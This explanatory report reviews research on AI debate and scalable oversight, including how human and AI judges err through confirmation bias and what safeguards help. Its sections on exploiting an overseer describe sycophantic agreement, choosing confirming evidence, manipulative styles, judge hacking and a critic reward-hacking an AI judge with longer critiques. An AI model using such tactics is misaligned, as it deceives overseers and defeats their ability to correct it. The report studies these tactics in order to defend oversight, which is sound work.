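Discussing a question after reading a debate on it did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, small groups of judges read a debate, answered, and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. In another, each person discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant. These people had just read a debate on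 the same question, so another exchange may have added little.

A judge who is right about a little-known technology may only be able to point the others to arguments they have all read, whereas someone who has solved Wason's card puzzle can show other people why the answer is correct.

### Can AI judges take over?

If human judges bring their biases to a debate, AI judges might seem a better choice. In a second study, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of each of their human participants, including age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and asked it to judge as that person.

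| Judge | Right after debate |
|---|---|
| Human judges | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no description | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no description | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a description, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a description, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Surprisingly, giving a model a description of a person's beliefs, including false ones, made it more accurate than either the person or the unmodified model. But the model did not judge much like that person. It gave the same verdict as the person in 66% of debates with the description and 68% without it. Two independent judges who were each right 70% of the time would agree in 58% of cases. Such a model may be a useful extra judge, but it is a poor way to find out how people with biases would respond to a debate.

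Carro and colleagues did not find the same advantage. They tested models that had no assigned beliefs and models that they had instructed to hold a true or false general view. Without instructions, the results were:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
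| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already had the facts, so they had little to gain. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it gives the judge missing information than when the judge has to revise a belief.

All six models were more accurate before any debate than the human judges were after one, so an overseer would have been more accurate copying even the weakest model's first answer. The models could answer this well only because the claims were matters of public record. Debate is intended for questions that no trusted model can answer, but researchers have to use easier ones so that they can check the verdicts.

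When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a particular view, its results resembled those of the biased doctors. With a true view, the model's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% after debate but fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy. With a false view, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. The same debates moved the model further towards whichever view it started with. Other models behaved differently. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false view rose from 4% to 20% after debate. All these models were given their "beliefs" as instructions, and they may have been following those instructions instead of weighing the arguments.

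In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer. Requiring the panel to reach a consensus reduced its accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different personal descriptions, so the mix of models may not have caused the improvement.

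Elasky and Nakasako tested AI judges on coding and reasoning tasks in which the debaters could choose their own answers. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw the debaters' answers without the arguments did at least as well as judges in either setup. The main problem arose when both debaters were wrong. Judges tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so.

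The human judges in the experiments on COVID-19 and new technologies never faced two wrong answers, because one of the two was always right. Mr L's doctor would face two wrong answers if he actually had an underactive thyroid and two AIs debated whether he had depression or Alzheimer's. Each AI could expose the weaknesses in the other's case, but she might still choose one of the two diagnoses.

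## How can an AI system exploit an overseer's bias?

The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments didn't know what the judges believed, and the researchers hadn't trained the debaters to win. Training a system on overseers' verdicts makes whatever they approve of more common in its output, including methods of persuasion that would work just as well for a false claim. The system might learn to agree with what an overseer already thinks, pick true arguments that suit her beliefs, or write in a style that sways her regardless of the merits of its case.

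### Agreeing with the overseer

An AI system can win an overseer's approval by agreeing with her. Based on how often judges accepted the AI's answers in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 consultancies, a system that always took the judge's side would have won approval in about 86% of sessions, compared with 84% for one that always argued for the truth. This calculation is not in their paper, and the gap is small enough to be chance. But even if the two strategies worked equally well, agreeing would be easier, because it requires only a guess at the judge's opinion, which her questions might reveal, rather than knowledge of which claims are true.

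*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews several studies from 2025 that found sycophancy in many models. Wang and colleagues found that a simple statement of opinion from the user led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). Fanous and colleagues found that models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed.

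People also seem to like sycophantic replies. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet they rated its replies higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. In a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Asking overseers whether a system seems biased is therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy.

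### Choosing true evidence that fits

A system can use an overseer's confirmation bias to mislead them without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the other two.

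| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instructions about sequences behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. If someone guessed "numbers that increase by two", it might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Most people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but they became far less sure of their wrong guesses. In the random-sequence group, 16% dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable.

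The researchers told another version of the chatbot to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. That is twice the share among users of the chatbot without that instruction, although each group had only about 100 people and the difference could be due to chance. The choice of examples may matter more than the flattery.

An overseer could fall into the same trap when testing an AI system. Suppose she suspects that the system makes mistakes only on long medical files, and she asks it for examples. If it gives her three long files, all with real mistakes, she will feel she has confirmed her suspicion, but she won't know that it makes just as many mistakes on short files.

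Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a sycophantic AI system can mislead even someone with no confirmation bias. Such a system draws examples that would be typical if the person's hypothesis were true, whereas an honest one draws them from the world as it is. If she treats the sycophantic system's examples as a fair sample and applies Bayes' rule, she will become surer of her hypothesis whether it is right or wrong. Across many such people who guess different hypotheses, the average belief stays where it started, so the group gets no closer to the truth even though each person feels that she is learning.

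Suppose Mr L's doctor is 80% sure that her next patient is depressed, but he has Alzheimer's disease. In a depressed patient's file, two-thirds of the items favour depression and one-third favour Alzheimer's, while in the file of a patient with Alzheimer's it is the other way round. Each item should therefore double or halve her odds. She asks an AI for nine items. A typical fair sample would contain three for depression and six against, but a system that matched the sample to her guess would show her six for and three against. With the items in a well-mixed order, her belief in depression would end at:

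| Doctor | After a fair sample | After a sample matched to her guess |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (*w* = 1) | 33% | 97% |
| Biased (*w* = 0.5) | 80% | 99% |

The fair sample corrects the unbiased doctor's view but doesn't change the biased doctor's. The matched sample misleads both doctors, and the biased doctor may think it is balanced because a third of it contradicts her view.

The experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot chooses confirming examples, but not why, or how much of this behaviour comes from rewarding it for approval. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on human ratings may have taught it to agree, but it may also treat a request for help as a request to verify the guess, or continue the conversation in the most consistent way.

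A system can also select evidence to persuade an overseer of a claim they don't yet believe. Suppose Mr L's doctor distrusts brain scans but takes families' reports seriously. A system arguing for Alzheimer's could leave out the scan and quote Mr L's wife. Good teachers also choose examples that suit their listeners, but the choice becomes exploitation if the system would have found an equally persuasive quotation for a wrong diagnosis. To choose well, the system needs an estimate of the doctor's beliefs, like those that Tang and colleagues' system made.

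In a debate, the opponent can supply what the first AI left out, but only if it also chooses well what to present. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues examined 161 wrong verdicts by human judges. They attributed most of those in debates to a poor performance by the debater with the right answer, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

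### Why training finds these methods without intent

A system can learn these methods without planning to deceive anyone. Random mistakes by the judge raise and lower the scores of all kinds of answer, so they largely cancel out over training. But a systematic mistake, such as a preference for agreement, raises the score of the same kind of answer every time.

Training can turn an overseer's small preference for agreement into a large change in a system's behaviour. Suppose a system starts by agreeing with half of the mistaken judges and correcting the other half, and each round of training changes the shares of the two behaviours in proportion to the approval they receive. With the approval rates from the COVID-19 consultancies, 81% for agreeing and 75% for correcting, the system would agree with more than 90% of mistaken judges after 30 rounds. Real training is more complicated, but it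 amplifies small differences in reward in a similar way.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts replace human ratings. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. They used the correct answers only for measurement. For each solution, they averaged eight verdicts to reduce random error.

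The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. Averaging could not remove mistakes that the judge made every time. Without the correct answers, the developers would have seen only the rising reward and might have mistaken it for progress.

Adding an opponent reduced the problem but also created a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic was rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong. Because the judge favoured length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also describe work by Wells and colleagues in which debaters became more accurate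 at solving maths problems while the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so a rise in accuracy doesn't rule out exploitation.

In older work on human feedback, cited by Kenton and colleagues, Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed. Human overseers give far fewer verdicts than an AI judge, so training should find their weaknesses more slowly. But developers often train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then use it to score many more answers. If the reward model has learned the raters' bias, the AI system can learn to exploit that bias without any more human ratings.

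None of these results shows how quickly a system would learn to exploit confirmation bias in particular. A preference for longer answers applies to every question in the same way, whereas confirmation bias favours different answers for different people. To exploit it, a system has to infer what each overseer believes or learn which beliefs most overseers share.

### Style in detective debates

Human judges also respond to style, even when two AIs argue against each other. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had one AI accuse the real culprit in a detective story and another accuse an innocent suspect. Each gave three speeches: an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. They could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any.

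For each of four stories, the researchers produced an ordinary debate and sixteen versions in which one side used a manipulative style, making 68 debates in all. The four manipulative styles were anchoring the judge on an early impression, reasoning fallaciously, using technical jargon and writing at unnecessary length. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra $0.50 for naming the culprit.

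| Manipulation | Shift towards the side that used it (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The four manipulations together had a statistically significant effect, but no single one did. A side's chance of winning was about 17 points higher when it used a manipulation than when its opponent did. The 8.6-point shift is half of that difference. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so part of their effect may have come from their content rather than their style.

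The debates were hard to judge. Participants were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. If equal numbers saw each order, they were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than guessing. Close decisions like these are easy to sway, so the same manipulations might have less effect where the evidence is clearer.

These figures also suggest that about 60% of people chose the first speaker, whether or not that speaker was right. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect. However, the speaking order was fixed for each story, so the suspects the first speakers accused may simply have looked guiltier. In earlier work by Carro's group, judges tended to favour the second speaker instead.

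Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because it is difficult to manipulate through text alone. Their participants also had little reason to suspect anyone before reading the debate. The study therefore shows that style can affect an overseer's verdict, but it is not evidence that a debater can exploit her existing beliefs.

The method of choosing the debates probably made the effect larger. The researchers showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and replaced it with a new version unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. An AI that wrote in one of these styles without such screening might persuade fewer people. But training a system on judges' verdicts is also a kind of screening, with far more attempts.

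The researchers gave the manipulations to the side accusing the real culprit as often as to the other side, so the manipulations could make people more accurate or less. If people are right 52% of the time without any manipulation, a shift of 8.6 points takes them to about 61% when the truthful side uses one and about 43% when the other side does. The danger for an overseer is that the outcome of a debate partly reflects which AI had the more effective style.

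Recognising the manipulation may offer some protection. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were asked to identify it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

### If both sides use the same style

In practice, both debaters could learn the same tricks. Liu and colleagues gave a manipulation to only one side at a time, so they didn't test this. If a manipulation helped each side equally, as their statistical model would imply, the effects would cancel out and the judge would be no worse off. This seems plausible for jargon, since neither side gains by sounding like an expert if both do.

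But a style can harm a judge without favouring either side. Suppose she is right 70% of the time when both AIs write plainly. When both write at great length, she gives up on half the debates and guesses, so she is right only 60% of the time and her discernment falls from 40 points to 20.

Some methods also help one debater more than the other. Only one debater can make the first impression. Both can use fallacies, but a debater with good evidence has less need of them. In the maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the two AIs had different roles, and the critic benefited from the judge's preference for length.

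### Judge hacking and the limits of a safety argument

Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic mistakes. Carro and colleagues take the term from a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata. They say the paper shows that such mistakes could let a dishonest debater win. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, which also include limited attention and limited expertise.

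The problem matters for anyone who wants to rely on debate in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes Buhl and colleagues' definition of a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), also by Buhl and colleagues, outlines one for systems trained through debate. The UK's AI Security Institute produced this outline. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, researchers at the institute discuss how the outline depends on human judgment.

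In one theory of AI debate, two AIs break a large question into smaller ones until they reach some that a person can answer, and her answers decide the debate. If her mistakes are random, asking her again or asking several people will reveal the right answer. If she and everyone like her get a question wrong every time, more asking won't help, and an honest debater whose case depends on that question will lose. No debate rule can make up for a judge who might be wrong about everything, so a safety case based on debate has to assume a limit on systematic mistakes.

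One could assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution μ, although nobody knows which questions those are. It is hard to say what μ should be, because the questions people normally face may be very different from the ones trained debaters put to them. Debaters could learn to steer towards unusual questions that people nearly always get wrong, even if such questions rarely come up in ordinary life.

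Suppose a judge answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly. A dishonest debater can make its case in 100 ways, each ending in a different question for her. If she has an independent 1% chance of getting each question wrong, the debater has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that she gets wrong. Testing her accuracy on ordinary questions would not reveal this weakness.

Confirmation bias could make the search much shorter. Mr L's doctor may judge nearly all her cases well and still misread the evidence about Mr L, because she has already decided that he is depressed. A debater defending that diagnosis could steer the argument towards whether his forgetfulness is just poor concentration, a question she has already answered wrongly. The honest debater would need evidence that doesn't depend on her answer, such as a scan she would accept.

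Measuring ε is also difficult. A reader of the institute's post asked how an experiment could measure it on questions nobody can answer. One reply was to compare people's usual answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. This would reveal errors from carelessness and ignorance, but not a bias that the experts share.

Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that only experiments on people can settle such uncertainties about human reasoning and bias. One round of experiments before training would not be enough, because training changes the questions the debaters put to people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises alignment safety cases more generally for paying too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. An estimate of human error would likewise need new tests whenever the debaters learned something new.

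### Do debaters adapt to what a judge believes?

A debater that knows the judge's beliefs could aim its arguments at them, but there is little evidence that AI debaters do this. Liu and colleagues didn't tailor their manipulations to individual participants. The finding in the title of a 2025 study by Carro's group, *AI debaters are more persuasive when arguing in alignment with their own beliefs*, is about the debaters' beliefs rather than adapting to the judge. If that finding holds for factual questions, an AI might defend its own mistaken view more persuasively than a falsehood that researchers assigned to it.

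Rahman and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using AI judges that played people with particular beliefs. The judges were about equally accurate whether or not the debaters knew those beliefs, so knowing them did no visible harm. But both debaters had the same information, neither was trained to use it to win, and an AI playing a sceptic may be easier to correct than a real sceptic.

Knowing the judge may help the honest side more than the dishonest side when she is wrong. If Mr L's doctor wrongly suspects depression, the AI defending that diagnosis can win by saying little, while its opponent needs to know which evidence for Alzheimer's she would take seriously. This advantage depends on one side having to argue against her belief. If a system can choose which answer to defend and is rewarded based on her verdict, the approval rates in the COVID-19 consultancies suggest that it would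 learn to choose the answer she already believes.

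## Which safeguards limit the exploitation of bias?

Researchers have tested several safeguards against relying too much on AI, but few against confirmation bias in particular. The simplest is for an overseer to record her own answer before she sees the AI's, so that she can't adopt the AI's answer without noticing that she has changed her mind. The record also lets other people count her mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a proposal by Goddard and colleagues to measure how often a person gives up an initially correct answer because of wrong output from the system.

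*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people were less likely to accept wrong recommendations if they answered before seeing the AI's advice. However, radiologists who answered first made less use of the advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Some of the benefit may come from getting participants to think about the question at all. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) warns that people who see a question and the AI's advice together have less reason to engage with the task, which can make over-reliance look artificially high. An overseer who already takes her job seriously may therefore gain less from answering first.

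Recording an answer may also commit an overseer to it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice that was far from their first judgment, but also one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong disagreement. Recording a probability might make it easier for her to change her mind, because she can go from 80% to 60% without saying she was wrong. This still needs testing.

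### Making people stop and think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting a decision so that the person has to think about it. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In the three forcing versions, people either answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

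| | No AI | Ordinary AI | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't remove it, since people still did much better without the AI on the questions it got wrong. The paper doesn't calculate discernment, but its table allows a rough estimate. When the AI was right, people must have chosen its ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary versions and 67% with forcing, so discernment rose from about 8 points to 19.

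With forcing, people made more right choices when the AI was wrong but slightly fewer when it was right, so the total hardly changed. If both effects are real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with an AI that was right more than about 79% of the time. People would still catch more of the AI's mistakes, which may matter more to an overseer.

People found the forcing versions more complex and tended to like and trust an interface less when it helped them avoid the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved performance on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The three forms of forcing had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. It also didn't measure how people treated suggestions that agreed or disagreed with their existing beliefs.

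### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment with extra instructions meant to reduce biased weighing directly. They told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The question reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. They found the same in a second experiment, in which people chose questions to test a guess about someone's personality.

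An overseer who tries to consider the opposite should question whatever she currently believes. If she agrees with the AI, she should ask why its answer might be wrong. But if Mr L's doctor suspects depression and the AI names Alzheimer's, asking why the AI might be wrong would only help her defend her own diagnosis. She needs to ask why depression might be wrong. An interface that always asks people to criticise the AI could therefore strengthen confirmation bias in the cases where the AI could correct them.

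*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says earlier work showed that people over-rely on AI less when they have to consider why it might be wrong. It appears to cite the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but none of the three designs they reported asked people to do this. The best evidence that considering the opposite helps still comes from experiments without AI.

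Training is meant to make such habits last. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) taught people about confirmation bias and other biases with a video or a computer game. Both reduced bias immediately and at least two months later. In a 2019 study, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave similar training to 290 graduate students in professional programmes, some before and some after they solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students didn't know that the case tested their training. Students trained before the case were less likely to choose the worse solution, the one that confirmed the case's initial hypothesis.

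This is encouraging because nobody reminded the students about bias while they worked on the case. But an AI system might adapt to what each person believes, which the case materials didn't do. Buçinca and colleagues also cite clinical studies in which interventions at the time of a decision improved diagnosis more than education did.

### Is it enough to be aware of bias?

The EU AI Act's article on human oversight relies partly on making overseers aware of bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the output. They must also enable overseers to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or reverse it. The article doesn't mention confirmation bias.

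These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that recent amendments postponed the rules from the original date of 2 August 2026.

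Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that suppliers may treat the Act's duty on automation bias as a requirement to display a notice. They argue that the law should instead require measures that make the bias less likely. The organisation that uses the system controls some of the causes, such as workload and training, but the article's explicit duty falls on the supplier. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because a single bad decision rarely proves that the overseer was biased.

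They also warn that overseers may discount the AI too much. Suppose the doctor is 80% sure of depression and the AI, which is right 75% of the time, names Alzheimer's. Her belief in depression should fall to 57%. If a warning about automation bias leads her to treat the AI as right only 60% of the time, her belief falls only to 73%. The same warning would help if the AI wrongly agreed with her, because her confidence would rise to 86% instead of 92%. Such a warning can therefore reduce false reassurance but also weaken useful corrections.

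Awareness of bias alone probably does little to reduce it. In the 1984 study, asking people to be fair worked less well than asking them a specific question, and Taber and Lodge's best-informed students mostly chose arguments for their own side even after being asked to be even-handed. Neither study tested a notice about automation bias, so its effect on overseers is uncertain.

### Showing evidence without a recommendation

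Another approach changes what the overseer sees. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each possible answer and doesn't have to recommend one. The person decides which possibilities to explore. This makes it harder to defer to the AI's answer, but a doctor who explores only her favourite diagnosis could still miss the evidence for another.

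Le and colleagues tested a version of this with 302 people, who judged whether twelve houses had a low, medium or high price. The model gave the wrong answer for half of the houses. One group saw the model's answer with the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the answer, and a third saw evidence for and against each of the three price ranges. The discernment figures below are not in the paper and were calculated from unrounded percentages.

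| What people saw | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Evidence for the hidden answer | 59% | 54% | 5 points |
| Evidence for and against every answer | 76% | 53% | 22 points |

Seeing evidence on every answer made people much better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and did not slow them down. But it did not protect them when the evidence was misleading. For example, the evidence on one expensive house pointed to a medium price, and everyone chose that price.

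Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. He scored their estimates by average squared error, so lower scores were better. People who could click to see evidence for and against scored 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

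One possible reason is that only 63% of people in the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. A separate group that saw all of it automatically scored 0.185, although chance could explain this difference too. The model was also right in 15 of the 20 cases the experiment drew on, so following a recommendation was a better strategy than in the housing study. Neither experiment recorded what people thought before they saw the evidence, so neither shows whether evaluative AI corrects an existing belief.

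Another safeguard is to show people arguments both for and against a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using ChatGPT. Some read a single explanation, while others read arguments for both sides. Compared with the first group, those who read both sides were more accurate when the single explanation was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. Showing both sides was also not significantly better than showing the retrieved source passages.

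The models were from 2023, but newer ones could show the same trade-off. If a system is usually right, an equally polished defence of the wrong answer will sometimes mislead people. Debates add rebuttals, which may explain why they have sometimes helped judges more, but they have not clearly corrected strong false beliefs.

### Making claims easy to check

The results with source passages suggest giving overseers something they can check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than solving the problem alone. Mr L's doctor would find it easier to check a quotation linked to its page in the patient's file than a long argument about his symptoms.

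*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people could click to reveal two evidence passages before accepting or declining an AI's verdict on a claim. Explanations didn't increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants' comments suggested that they often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. The comments are useful evidence of how people check, but they don't measure how many mistakes people caught.

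Rejecting an answer should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who could correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to make corrections if this took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. An approval screen where overseers can approve with one click but must write a report to reject would add to their bias.

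Quotations that an overseer can check can still give a false picture if the system selects them, as the human consultants did in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. One remedy is to add items that the system did not choose. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people found the rule far more often when the chatbot drew its examples at random than when it chose them freely. An overseer could similarly read some randomly selected pages of a file, although nobody has tested this in a realistic oversight task.

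An overseer who can question the system can ask about what is missing. Research cited by *Annie, Are You Okay?* found that conversations can help people use advice better than fixed explanations do, but can also lead them to over-rely on the AI when it is wrong. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, questioning exposed only about a fifth of the model's mistakes. The research guidelines written by GPT-4 didn't help either, so overseers should get at least some of their questions from a source other than the system they are checking.

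### Changing the system's incentives and information

The safeguards so far leave a system free to look for an overseer's weaknesses. Developers could reduce its incentive to do so by rewarding it for being right instead of winning approval. For example, they could score a diagnostic system against diagnoses that later tests confirmed. Developers already reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, where software can check many of them. But this works only when someone can find out the right answer, and oversight matters most when nobody can easily do that. It is also unclear whether a system rewarded for accuracy on easy questions would stop appealing to people's existing beliefs on hard ones.

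A second measure is to withhold the overseer's opinion from the system, since sycophancy often begins when a user says what she thinks. The system may still guess her view from her questions, and an honest system sometimes needs to know her objection to answer it. A reasonable compromise is to have the system gather evidence without knowing her view, then give it her objections. In the only close test so far, by Rahman and colleagues, hiding the judges' assigned beliefs from the debaters made little difference, but the judges were AI models.

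Developers could also require a system to disclose the strongest argument against its own answer. This would address the one-sided selection of arguments, but a system could comply by offering a weak argument that is easy to dismiss. The closest tests are of paired explanations and debates, and neither shows that a system will reliably make the best case against its own answer. Costello and colleagues tested a more modest rule, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This made GPT-4o less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories, but it still raised people's belief in them.

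### Adding an overseer with a different view

An organisation can also ask for approval from two people who start with different beliefs. The table gives a rough estimate of what this might achieve, based on the acceptance rates that Rahman and colleagues found in the COVID-19 consultancies. It assumes that the two judges decide independently and that the AI's answer passes only if both accept it. Rahman and colleagues did not test such pairs.

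| Who judges the AI's answer | Passes when right | Passes when wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge who already agrees with it | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| Two judges who already agree with it | 80% | 66% | 15 points |
| One who agrees and one who disagrees | 67% | 41% | 26 points |

The mixed pair lets through half as many wrong answers as the single judge, but it also blocks a third of the right ones. A blocked answer should therefore lead to another check, not automatic rejection. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because two people often know the same facts and make the same mistakes. It would disappear if one person copied the other, so they should record their judgments separately.

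According to the European Commission's text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule doesn't require the verifiers to have different prior beliefs. Laux and Ruschemeier list more diverse teams among common ways to reduce bias, but they present no test of such teams as AI overseers.

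### Asking an AI judge for a second opinion

A second AI can check far more material than a busy colleague, but it may also defer to another reviewer's verdict. In November 2026, *Grounded but Not Immune* reported tests of AI judges that could run code, search databases and inspect files before deciding whether another AI had completed its task. The researchers added a note claiming that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the verdict the judge gave without the note. A single false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks.

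In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the work because a note said it was incomplete. In 67–75% of their harmful verdict changes, the two Claude models tested likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. They also changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations, so telling them to look harder may not help. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

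The notes sometimes helped. When a judge was wrong without a note, the note was right, and the judge often accepted the correction. The researchers tried four ways to reduce the harm with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Measure | Correct verdicts that a false note overturned | Wrong verdicts that a true note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
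| Guidance drawn from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each point | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The warning saved 13 of every 100 correct verdicts but lost 18 of every 100 possible corrections. If every note contradicts the judge, as in this experiment, the warning improves overall accuracy only if the judge is right on its own more than about 58% of the time. The researchers knew what kind of note to warn about, so the warning might work less well against other cues.

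In a separate test of the note's wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deferred more to assertions that an error existed than to requests to check for one. An overseer should therefore ask an AI judge specific questions and get its verdict before revealing her own. Even then, the judge's agreement is weak evidence if the judge and the first AI tend to make the same mistakes.

### A worked oversight session

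In this example, the doctor uses these safeguards together for Mr L. The details and probabilities are invented, and nobody has tested the whole combination. Using all the safeguards would take much longer than reading a recommendation, so the combination is best suited to decisions where a mistake would be serious.

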